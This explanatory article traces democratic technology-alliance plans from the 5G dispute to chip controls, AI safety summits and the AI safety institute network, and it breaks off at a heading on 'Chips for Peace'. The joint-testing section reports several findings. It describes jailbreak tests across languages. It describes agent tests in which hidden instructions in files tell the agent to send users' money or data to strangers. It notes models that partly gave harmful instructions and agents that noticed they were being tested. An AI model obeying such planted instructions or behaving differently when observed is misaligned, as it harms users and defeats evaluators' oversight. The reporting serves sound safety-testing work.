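# How proposals for technology alliances among democracies turned to frontier AI after 2023

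## Technology alliance proposals in the 5G years, 2019 to 2022

A technology alliance of democracies is a group of states that would share technology and rules with one another and deny some of the technology to rivals, chiefly China. Unlike in an ordinary trade or research pact, states would join at least partly because they are democracies. Between 2019 and 2022, politicians, think tanks and a US government commission drew up several such plans. The immediate cause was a dispute over Chinese equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, and artificial intelligence was one of many technologies they covered. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, governments and AI companies refocused the idea on the most capable AI models and the hardware used to train and run them.

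### Frontier models, compute and chokepoints

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a face-recognition system, the kind of AI that worried governments in 2020, does one job. A frontier model may be ordinary two years later.

Companies train a frontier AI model by having computers process a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Compute is the computing power needed to train the model and run it for users, and it comes from advanced chips in data centers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Chips and data centers are the bottom layers of the "AI stack", with cloud software, models and applications above them.

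A government that wants to influence who builds frontier models can look for a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require a government license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman traced this kind of power to the structure of economic networks. Businesses converge on a few hubs because a service becomes more valuable as more users join, and because large providers are cheaper. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted an efficient replacement for the telex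 and were not thinking about coercion. But a bank that leaves such a system on its own loses its connection to all the others, so whoever has legal authority over the hub can do real damage by shutting someone out. Farrell and Newman called this the "chokepoint effect" and paired it with a "panopticon effect", the ability of a state with access to a hub to read what passes through it.

Farrell and Newman's cases were banking and the internet. Their reasoning applies to physical goods only when there are few suppliers, because a buyer refused by one of many can go to another. A state also needs jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies able to use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman argued that when several states share control of the hubs, they may have to coordinate, since otherwise the target can turn to whichever state holds out.

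### The dispute over Huawei

In the 5G dispute, governments applied the same reasoning defensively. Huawei, a Chinese company, was the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment, and a country that built its network from Huawei parts might be giving Beijing control of a hub. Australia and the United States barred the company from their 5G networks, and Washington pressed its allies to do the same, threatening to withhold intelligence from those that refused.

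*The Security of 5G* (2020), a report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, traces how American pressure changed Britain's policy on Huawei. In January 2020 ministers kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of the network and let it supply the rest, up to a limit of 35 percent. Britain's security agencies had advised that they could manage the risk. In May the United States imposed sanctions that cut Huawei off from reliable chip manufacturing, which made it much harder for British officials to vouch for the quality of its future equipment. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from 2021 and ordered the removal of existing equipment by 2027. By the committee's account, the technical consequences of the sanctions decided the matter, after American warnings about espionage had not been enough.

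### The plans and their members

The British government was meanwhile looking for other suppliers. In late May 2020 The Times reported that Downing Street was planning a "D10", a club of ten democracies that would create alternatives to Chinese 5G equipment and other technologies, possibly by steering investment to companies in the member states. According to Dawn's *Britain calls for 5G club of nations to cut out Huawei*, a Downing Street spokesman confirmed only that Britain was seeking new entrants to the market and had been speaking to allies about it.

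In October 2020, Jared Cohen, a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a "T-12" of "techno-democracies" in the Foreign Affairs article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*. They modeled it on the G7, which began as an informal talk among finance ministers in the White House library. Like the G7, the T-12 would have had no treaty or secretariat.

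In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up, proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition in *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of its final report. The commission asked the State Department to lead the effort to build it. The coalition would align its members' policies in seven areas, including technical standards, export controls and the training of AI specialists. Defense One (2021) observed that many of the commission's recommendations matched the Biden administration's existing priorities, such as supply chains.

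The most detailed proposal came from CNAS and partner institutes in Berlin and Tokyo. *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), written after three online workshops and a survey, set out membership rules, voting procedures and how often members would meet. The American proposals came from a small group of connected people. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for *Common Code*, and Schmidt chaired the NSCAI. These connections probably explain some of the agreement among the 5G-era proposals.

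Three of them named their founding members.

| Plan | Founding members | Later or partial members |
|---|---|---|
| D10 | G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States), Australia, India, South Korea | |
| T-12 | Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | About 20 members within five years; candidates included Italy, the Netherlands, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan |
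| Rasser and colleagues | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | The EU, without a vote; India at a later stage |

Eight countries are on all three lists: the G7 without Italy, plus Australia and South Korea. The lists differ on other countries, most notably India, which the D10 and the T-12 included for its size and its technology sector. *Common Code* left India out of the founding group, citing its tradition of nonalignment and informal conversations in March 2020 in which Indian officials gave the impression that they would not be interested. All three proposals required members to be democracies, but each set other conditions too. *Common Code* required a large economy, broad technical capabilities and existing defense and intelligence ties, which ruled out most of the world's democracies.

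The D10 list left out Sweden and Finland, the home countries of Huawei's two main competitors, although the club's purpose was to find alternatives to Huawei.

### Threats and remedies

Huawei was the most pressing worry behind the plans. Rasser and colleagues warned that if Chinese firms dominated 5G networks, Beijing could collect enormous amounts of data and hold critical infrastructure at risk. These two dangers are in effect Farrell and Newman's panopticon and chokepoint. Another worry was the export of surveillance technology. Cohen and Fontaine cited CloudWalk, a Chinese company helping Zimbabwe develop a national facial recognition system. The NSCAI feared that easy access to such tools would entrench authoritarian governments and tempt weak democracies.

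The Defence Committee also examined standards bodies, the groups of companies and experts that decide how equipment from different makers works together. A company whose patented technology goes into a standard collects license fees from everyone who uses it. At 3GPP, the partnership that writes the global 5G standard, the committee found that 113 of 690 member organizations had joined through China's standards association and that Chinese companies held 10 of 57 chair and vice-chair posts, about a sixth in each case. China was a large and well-organized participant, and the committee's complaint that Britain and its allies had "stood back" seems more accurate than one witness's claim that China monopolized the bodies that set 5G standards.

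The obvious remedy was to find or create other suppliers. Robert Spalding, a retired US general, suggested to the committee that the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) buy radios jointly and in bulk to give manufacturers a reason to expand. Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the US House intelligence committee, wanted the five to adopt a single security standard. He argued that China could punish one country for excluding Huawei much more easily than five countries applying the same rule.

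Cohen and Fontaine backed open radio access networks, or Open RAN, as did *Common Code*. A radio access network consists of the masts, antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the system. Standards for this equipment leave gaps, so one maker's products often do not work with another's, and operators tend to buy everything from a single company. Open RAN would make the specifications for connecting the parts public, so that operators could mix suppliers and a smaller firm could compete by making one component well.

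The plans also called for funding for joint research. The NSCAI proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States, with the US government paying the start-up costs. Rasser and colleagues suggested a consortium to build chip factories costing 10 to 20 billion dollars each, and left wider joint research for later.

Of the 5G-era proposals, those on export controls came closest to what followed. *Common Code* recommended that members align their restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China, two years before the United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. Cohen and Fontaine proposed the same thing and noted that the democracies were well ahead of China in those machines. They left this task for a later stage, along with a digital currency and a doctrine for deterring cyberattacks.

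AI had a small part in these proposals, mostly as a matter of ethics and surveillance. *Common Code* repeatedly named AI as a field in which leadership would bring power, but its specific proposal on the use of such technology was a common set of norms for surveillance. The T-12's test case was a set of rules for facial recognition. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Democratic Source Code for a New U.S.-EU Tech Alliance* (2020) described AI as, among other things, an "instrument of authoritarian control". The T-12 article listed the safety of AI systems as one of several subjects on which members might exchange information, and suggested that they might also work on it cautiously with China and Russia. Computing power came up as a topic for joint research into new kinds of microelectronics.

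The NSCAI put AI at the center of its proposed coalition, as its mandate required. The coalition would work on ethical principles, privacy-preserving technology, data sharing and researcher exchanges, but its list of seven areas did not include sharing or withholding a particular class of very large models. The NSCAI also wanted closer ties to the Global Partnership on AI, a body founded in 2020 to promote responsible AI, whose 19 members included Brazil, Mexico and Singapore.

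### The market for 5G equipment

Few companies could build a mobile network. In a statement of July 2019, the Intelligence and Security Committee of the UK Parliament counted only three potential 5G suppliers to Britain: Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei. Worldwide, the top three suppliers held about 80 percent of the market by revenue and the top five more than 95 percent, according to research that the Defence Committee cited. Ian Levy of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave many reasons for this, including that margins are low, research costs are high, newcomers must pay for patents that the incumbents own, and cautious operators prefer to have one company to hold responsible when something breaks.

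The percentages below are from the research firm TrendForce. Tomás (2020) reported the 2019 shares and the 2020 forecast in the trade publication RCR Wireless, and the 2021 projection is from TrendForce's *Market Share of Top Three Suppliers of Base Stations* (2021).

| Supplier | Home country | 2019 | 2020 (forecast) | 2021 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 27.5 | 28.5 | 30 |
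| Ericsson | Sweden | 30 | 26.5 | 23.5 |
| Nokia | Finland | 24.5 | 22 | 20 |
| Samsung | South Korea | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| ZTE | China | 6.5 | 5 | – |

Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung together had 61 percent of the world market in 2019, and TrendForce still expected them to have 56 percent in 2021. TrendForce called the Chinese market the key to Huawei's lead. By July 2021 China's three big operators had put up 916,000 5G base stations, 70 percent of the world's total. Ericsson led outside China, where Dell'Oro Group (2021), another research firm, estimated that it took 35 to 40 percent of radio network revenue in 2020 and Nokia took 25 to 30 percent.

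Cohen and Fontaine wrote of a "Huawei-dominated oligopoly", but "oligopoly" was more accurate than "Huawei-dominated". Companies in Europe and South Korea already made most of what the democracies wanted to buy. Neither the United States nor any other member of the Five Eyes had a large supplier of its own, which helps explain why the matter looked so alarming from Washington and London. American companies were further back in the supply chain, providing chips and components, and US restrictions on these had already hurt Huawei.

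The allied position was weaker than the shares suggest, partly because Ericsson and Nokia did much of their manufacturing in China. Matt Beale, then a Vodafone director, told a conference in Prague in May 2019 that the industry had a single supply chain, which ran entirely through China. Operators also could not easily switch away from Huawei. Two thirds of the 4G base stations of BT, the largest British operator, were Huawei's, and companies were building 5G on top of their 4G equipment, often with the same supplier. BT's technology chief told MPs that removing Huawei within three years would mean blackouts across the country. Banning the company also reduced British operators' main suppliers from three to two, and James Sullivan, a cyber researcher at the defense think tank RUSI, warned the Defence Committee that this could increase the overall risk to the networks.

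The proposed members of the D10 disagreed on whether to exclude Chinese companies from their 5G networks. In June 2020 the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, found that the United States, Australia and Japan were removing Chinese equipment, France was excluding Huawei only from the core of its network, and India, Germany, Italy, Canada and South Korea were still letting Chinese companies take part in 5G trials. The foundation could not tell whether the D10 would fund a new manufacturer or existing ones, and thought that neither would help in the short term. The Defence Committee supported the D10 in principle but said that its purpose was "not yet clear". Chinese diplomats also threatened Germany with consequences and India with sanctions on Indian firms if they excluded Chinese companies.

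Some critics objected to technology alliances altogether. Graham Webster and Justin Sherman argued in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021) that "clubs of techno-democracies" would give up on a global internet and accept a world of rival blocs, each with its own trusted suppliers, even though people and their technologies remained connected across the blocs. They were responding to the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), whose leaders had first met in person that September and discussed trusted suppliers. A month after that summit, CNAS's *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies* (2021) still argued for a larger body. None of the proposed alliances formed as drafted, but smaller groups such as the Quad took up parts of the work.

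## Chip controls, safety summits and AI safety institutes, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the chips that companies use to train large AI models. A year later the United States and Britain each announced an institute to test such models for dangers. Both efforts needed allies, because Chinese factories could replace some American chipmaking machines with Dutch and Japanese ones, and testers in different countries could not compare results without common methods.

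### The chip controls of October 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the controls three weeks before they came out. He spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the NSCAI. Earlier administrations had tried to stay a couple of generations of technology ahead of their rivals, but Sullivan said the country now had to keep as large a lead as possible in fields such as advanced chips.

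The US Commerce Department's October 7 rules required exporters to get a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the department would normally refuse it. The rules covered chips that met both of two thresholds. A chip's processing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed matters because thousands of chips have to work on a large model together and constantly pass each other their results.

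Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that it could legally sell them because its chip-to-chip connection was slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed threshold, and the A800 and the newer H800 came under the controls too.

The department also wanted to stop China from making such chips itself. American companies needed a license to supply machines to Chinese factories that could make advanced chips, and American citizens and residents needed one to help those factories with production. The department also claimed authority over finished chips made abroad with American software or machinery. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, depends on both. At first, the department did not claim the same authority over chipmaking machines from other countries.

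### Dutch and Japanese machines

That left a large gap, because only three of the five biggest makers of chipmaking machines are American. ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government had never let it ship one to China. But ASML and Nikon of Japan were still selling China the previous generation, deep ultraviolet immersion machines. A skilled factory can make fairly advanced chips on these by printing each layer in several passes. If Dutch and Japanese firms also took the orders that American firms had to turn down, American firms would lose customers without much effect on China. This was the holdout problem Farrell and Newman had described.

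Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with Washington in late January 2023, but none of the three governments published its terms. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that new controls were coming, and from September 1 ASML needed a license to export its more advanced immersion machines. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from July 23. Neither government named China as the target, and both countries had large sales there and reason to fear retaliation. In early July, days after the Dutch published their rule, Beijing announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

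Chinese factories had months to buy machines before the agreed controls were enforced. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, partly because the company was filling old orders. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had no extreme ultraviolet machines and evidently made the processor with older ones.

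In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over two older ASML models that the Dutch rule had left out, on the grounds that they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later. When the United States extended its controls to foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The three governments had by then done much of what *Common Code* recommended in 2020, but the United States led the effort and they did not found an alliance.

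### Why compute looked like something to control

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the chip controls. The Commerce Department had justified the controls by citing weapons design, military AI and surveillance. ChatGPT made them important for general-purpose AI as well, because OpenAI had used the same kinds of chips to build a system that anyone could try, and the most obvious way to build a better one was to use more chips.

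Researchers already had evidence for this. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. The error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Models with lower error could also do things that smaller ones could not, such as write working programs, though the formula does not predict which abilities will appear.

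Training compute is also easy to estimate. It is roughly six FLOP multiplied by the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, more than sixty times as much. At 40 percent of top speed, a single A100 would need about 5,000 years to do that much computation, and 20,000 of them would need about three months. A government can control 20,000 chips from one supplier much more easily than ideas or software, because chips are physical goods that someone has to ship across borders, house and power.

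Lawmakers and officials soon wrote thresholds for training compute into rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Researchers began to propose offering countries chips in return for accepting safety rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that set how many chips countries could buy according to their tier.

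Compute tracked capability less closely than the thresholds implied. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model trained on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. By the formula above, V3 took around a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute but was the better model. Developers learn to do more with the same hardware, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year, perhaps more capable than a government meant to exempt. Still, DeepSeek had used American-designed chips, and its founder had said the shortage of advanced chips was the company's main problem.

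### Hiroshima and Bletchley

In 2023 governments tried two ways of cooperating on frontier models, and they differed most plainly in whether China took part.

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, ministerial talks about general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT, and tied the work to their "shared democratic values". Japan chose to hold the talks in the G7, whose fixed membership meant it did not have to decide which countries to invite. Agreement was also easier among a small group of democracies. The EU was drafting a binding law while the United States and Japan preferred voluntary commitments, but the seven governments and the EU took only five months to settle on wording that suited both approaches.

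On October 30 the G7 published a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for companies. Companies that follow the code test their models before release, partly with outside testers, watch for misuse afterward, publish the models' capabilities and limits, protect the models from theft, and work on ways to mark AI-generated content. In 2024 Japan gathered a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that support the process. In February 2025 the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, opened a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code, and about 20 organizations had answered by that April. The OECD publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them, but it does not verify them.

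Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. He was concerned about accidents and misuse that could do harm across borders, and on that view, excluding the country with the second-strongest AI industry would leave much of the problem unaddressed. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control.

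China sent a vice minister of science and technology to the Bletchley summit and joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose. They promised to keep meeting and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

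On the second day Sunak met a smaller group that did not include China. Ten governments and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta that governments should help test the next generation of models, before and after release. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. So even at Bletchley, where China helped describe the danger, it had no part in the testing, which would involve companies' secrets and knowledge about weapons. Only Singapore among the ten was on none of the three membership lists of the 5G years.

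### From national institutes to a network

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Britain's institute, UK AISI, grew out of a government task force that had started with £100 million and hired researchers from AI companies and universities. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Japan founded an institute in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed that year. In the EU, the new AI Office took on the work of a safety institute as well as enforcing the AI Act.

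The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before release. By December the two institutes had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, using access that both companies gave voluntarily.

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would consider a model too dangerous, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They had until the following summit to publish these thresholds, and several missed the deadline. Ten governments and the EU, the same group as on Bletchley's second day, signed a statement of intent to have their institutes cooperate.

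The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) referred back to that statement when it started work in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and they described their institutes as technical organizations. Members needed an institute or office with a government mandate for AI safety, but they did not have to be democracies. The membership still resembles the lists of the 5G years. Seven of the eight countries on all three lists joined, and Germany takes part through the EU. India and China did not join.

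### The joint tests

The network finished its first joint test just before the San Francisco meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes chose public question sets that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to compare methods, not find new dangers. The scores below are percentages.

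| Institute | School math | Reading comprehension | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning step by step |

On the math problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and records and traced the gap to two differences in how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much it let the model write.

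On the reading test, Llama scored more than nine points higher for the Americans than for the British. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions, and bugs played no part in the gap. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether the model makes something up. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, Llama would have passed the American test and failed the British and Singaporean ones. The Americans also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

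The second exercise, in February 2025, looked further at language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and nonviolent crime, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and had them translated into languages including Farsi, Korean, Malay and Telugu. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the ratings.

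Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning, then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The scores come mostly from single runs, and Vij and colleagues did not reveal which of the two models each score belonged to.

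Later in 2025 the members turned to testing AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the network's largest test to that date. Singapore led one part, which gave two unnamed models tasks in nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

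Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. The best results in the earlier test of conversations were around 99 percent. Agents were evidently harder to make safe than chatbots, but these figures exaggerate the difference because the agents' pass rate depends on competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, could not use the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. With 156 tasks per model and language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so their behavior is a poor guide to what they would do outside one.

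The AI judges did not do well enough to replace human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the reviewers in 23 percent of cases and the other in 28 percent, and they were too lenient in most languages. The judges classified one task as harmless even though it required an agent to move money from stolen accounts.

Britain led the other part of the exercise, on hacking, and Australia and the EU AI Office also ran tests. They gave two downloadable models standard hacking problems and varied the settings. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so UK AISI warned that the scores might understate the models' ability.

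The United States took part in neither the second exercise nor the third.

### The Paris summit and the new names

Washington's attitude had changed by the time France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. President Macron used it to promote investment and the spread of AI through the economy, and safety became one subject among several. Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and criticized European regulation. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the American institute did not take part in the summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government said the text had too little on national security and on how global governance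 would work in practice.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not address bias or free speech.

The American institute also changed its name in June. Axios had expected in late May that the new name would include "safety", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would keep testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers through voluntary agreements with companies, and would also evaluate rivals' AI systems. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Carvao (2025) read the new name as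 a turn from reducing long-term risk to competing internationally, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission. The center's tasks are consistent with both readings. The instruction about foreign regulation mattered most for the network, because it gave the United States a reason to be wary of common methods that another member might write into law.

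In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, described the network's purpose as the science of measuring what advanced AI can do. This was narrower than the 2024 mission, though close to what the joint tests had been about from the start. An American administration hostile to talk of AI safety could support this purpose, and the United States remained a member.

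### The network in 2026

The members have since concentrated on writing down how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists what they agreed on in San Diego. Testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. The members had not settled how much testers should publish about a dangerous capability, or how closely reports should follow a fixed template.

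In July 2026 the network met in Seoul with the same ten members and completed its first guidance document, for the companies and nonprofits that test models on behalf of others. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the guidance's advice on choosing test questions, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. The guidance builds on an earlier NIST document, so American work still shapes the network's methods. The next guidance will cover agents. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, recognizes that the network could help make test results comparable across countries. Of the network's ten members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed it.

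The American center is in a weaker position. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as a result of President Trump's campaign to have people say "super intelligence" instead of AI (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, though NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House (*US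 AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics told the Associated Press that political control could lead the center to soften its findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money.

The network of AI safety institutes has probably been the most practical result of the summits. Its members ran the same tests, found out why their scores differed and used what they learned to write instructions for testers, whereas the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code are texts that governments and companies endorsed. But the chip controls did far more to change what companies could do in these years, because they are legally binding.

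The network cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its joint tests did not need these powers because they used models that were already available and aimed to improve methods. The institutes depend on agreements like those of 2024 for access to unreleased models, and the American center's agreements are still voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This dependence matters most in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The EU is the exception among the members because its AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their makers. A testing method that the network agrees on could therefore gain legal force in Europe even if Washington never adopts it.

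## Researchers' plans to trade chips for safety rules, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies looked for ways to enforce international safety rules, which the AI safety institutes had no power to do. Several proposed the same bargain, in which states that regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard would get advanced chips and a share of the benefits of AI, and states that refused would get neither. The US chip controls of 2022 had shown that a few governments could withhold the chips, but those controls gave China no way to regain access by adopting safety rules.

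### The groundwork of 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four international bodies that governments might need as AI advanced. Ho worked at Google DeepMind, and the co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and a researcher from OpenAI.

| Body | Task | Model | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Expert reports on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
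| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Safety standards, help in applying them, perhaps inspections | The UN's civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Advanced AI for countries that cannot build it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Spreading technology that can also do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Safety research with ample computing power | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from the companies |

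Ho and colleagues only suggested this bargain, saying that states might accept the Governance Organization's rules if they had to do so to get the Collaborative's models or computing power. They also saw a drawback in starting with a club of like-minded countries, which could agree quickly but might find it harder to bring in others later.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, described enforcement in more detail. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies, so that international inspectors would not see the companies' secrets. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license companies that train large models, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP. A licensed data center could not rent its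 machines to an unlicensed developer. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

Trade bans are hard to maintain because each country would rather have the others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues suggested certifying only countries that enforce the bans. A country that kept trading with an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certification, so punishment would be the default and members would have to act together to prevent it. But such a strict agreement is harder to start, and if one very large market left, others might follow.

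The plan covered only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expected arms control to move slowly. They did not require members to be democracies. They wanted all UN states to contribute to the design, but thought a small group might have to go first.

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) called for a network of research labs in several democracies. The labs would build AI systems to defend people against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended it. Bengio thought authoritarian governments were more likely to make reckless decisions about AI, because they lack checks and balances and care most about keeping power. But he thought any single democracy might fail too, in which case the other countries in the network would have AI of similar strength.

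The labs would be independent nonprofits, funded mostly by governments, and their rules would forbid the use of AI for military or economic dominance. In earlier comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio described their work as classified research shared only within the network. An umbrella organization would coordinate the labs, perhaps pool their computing power, and share some safety methods with all countries, including nondemocratic ones. Bengio gave a reason for democracies to work on the most capable systems together and in secret, but he did not rely on withholding chips.

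### Chips for Peace

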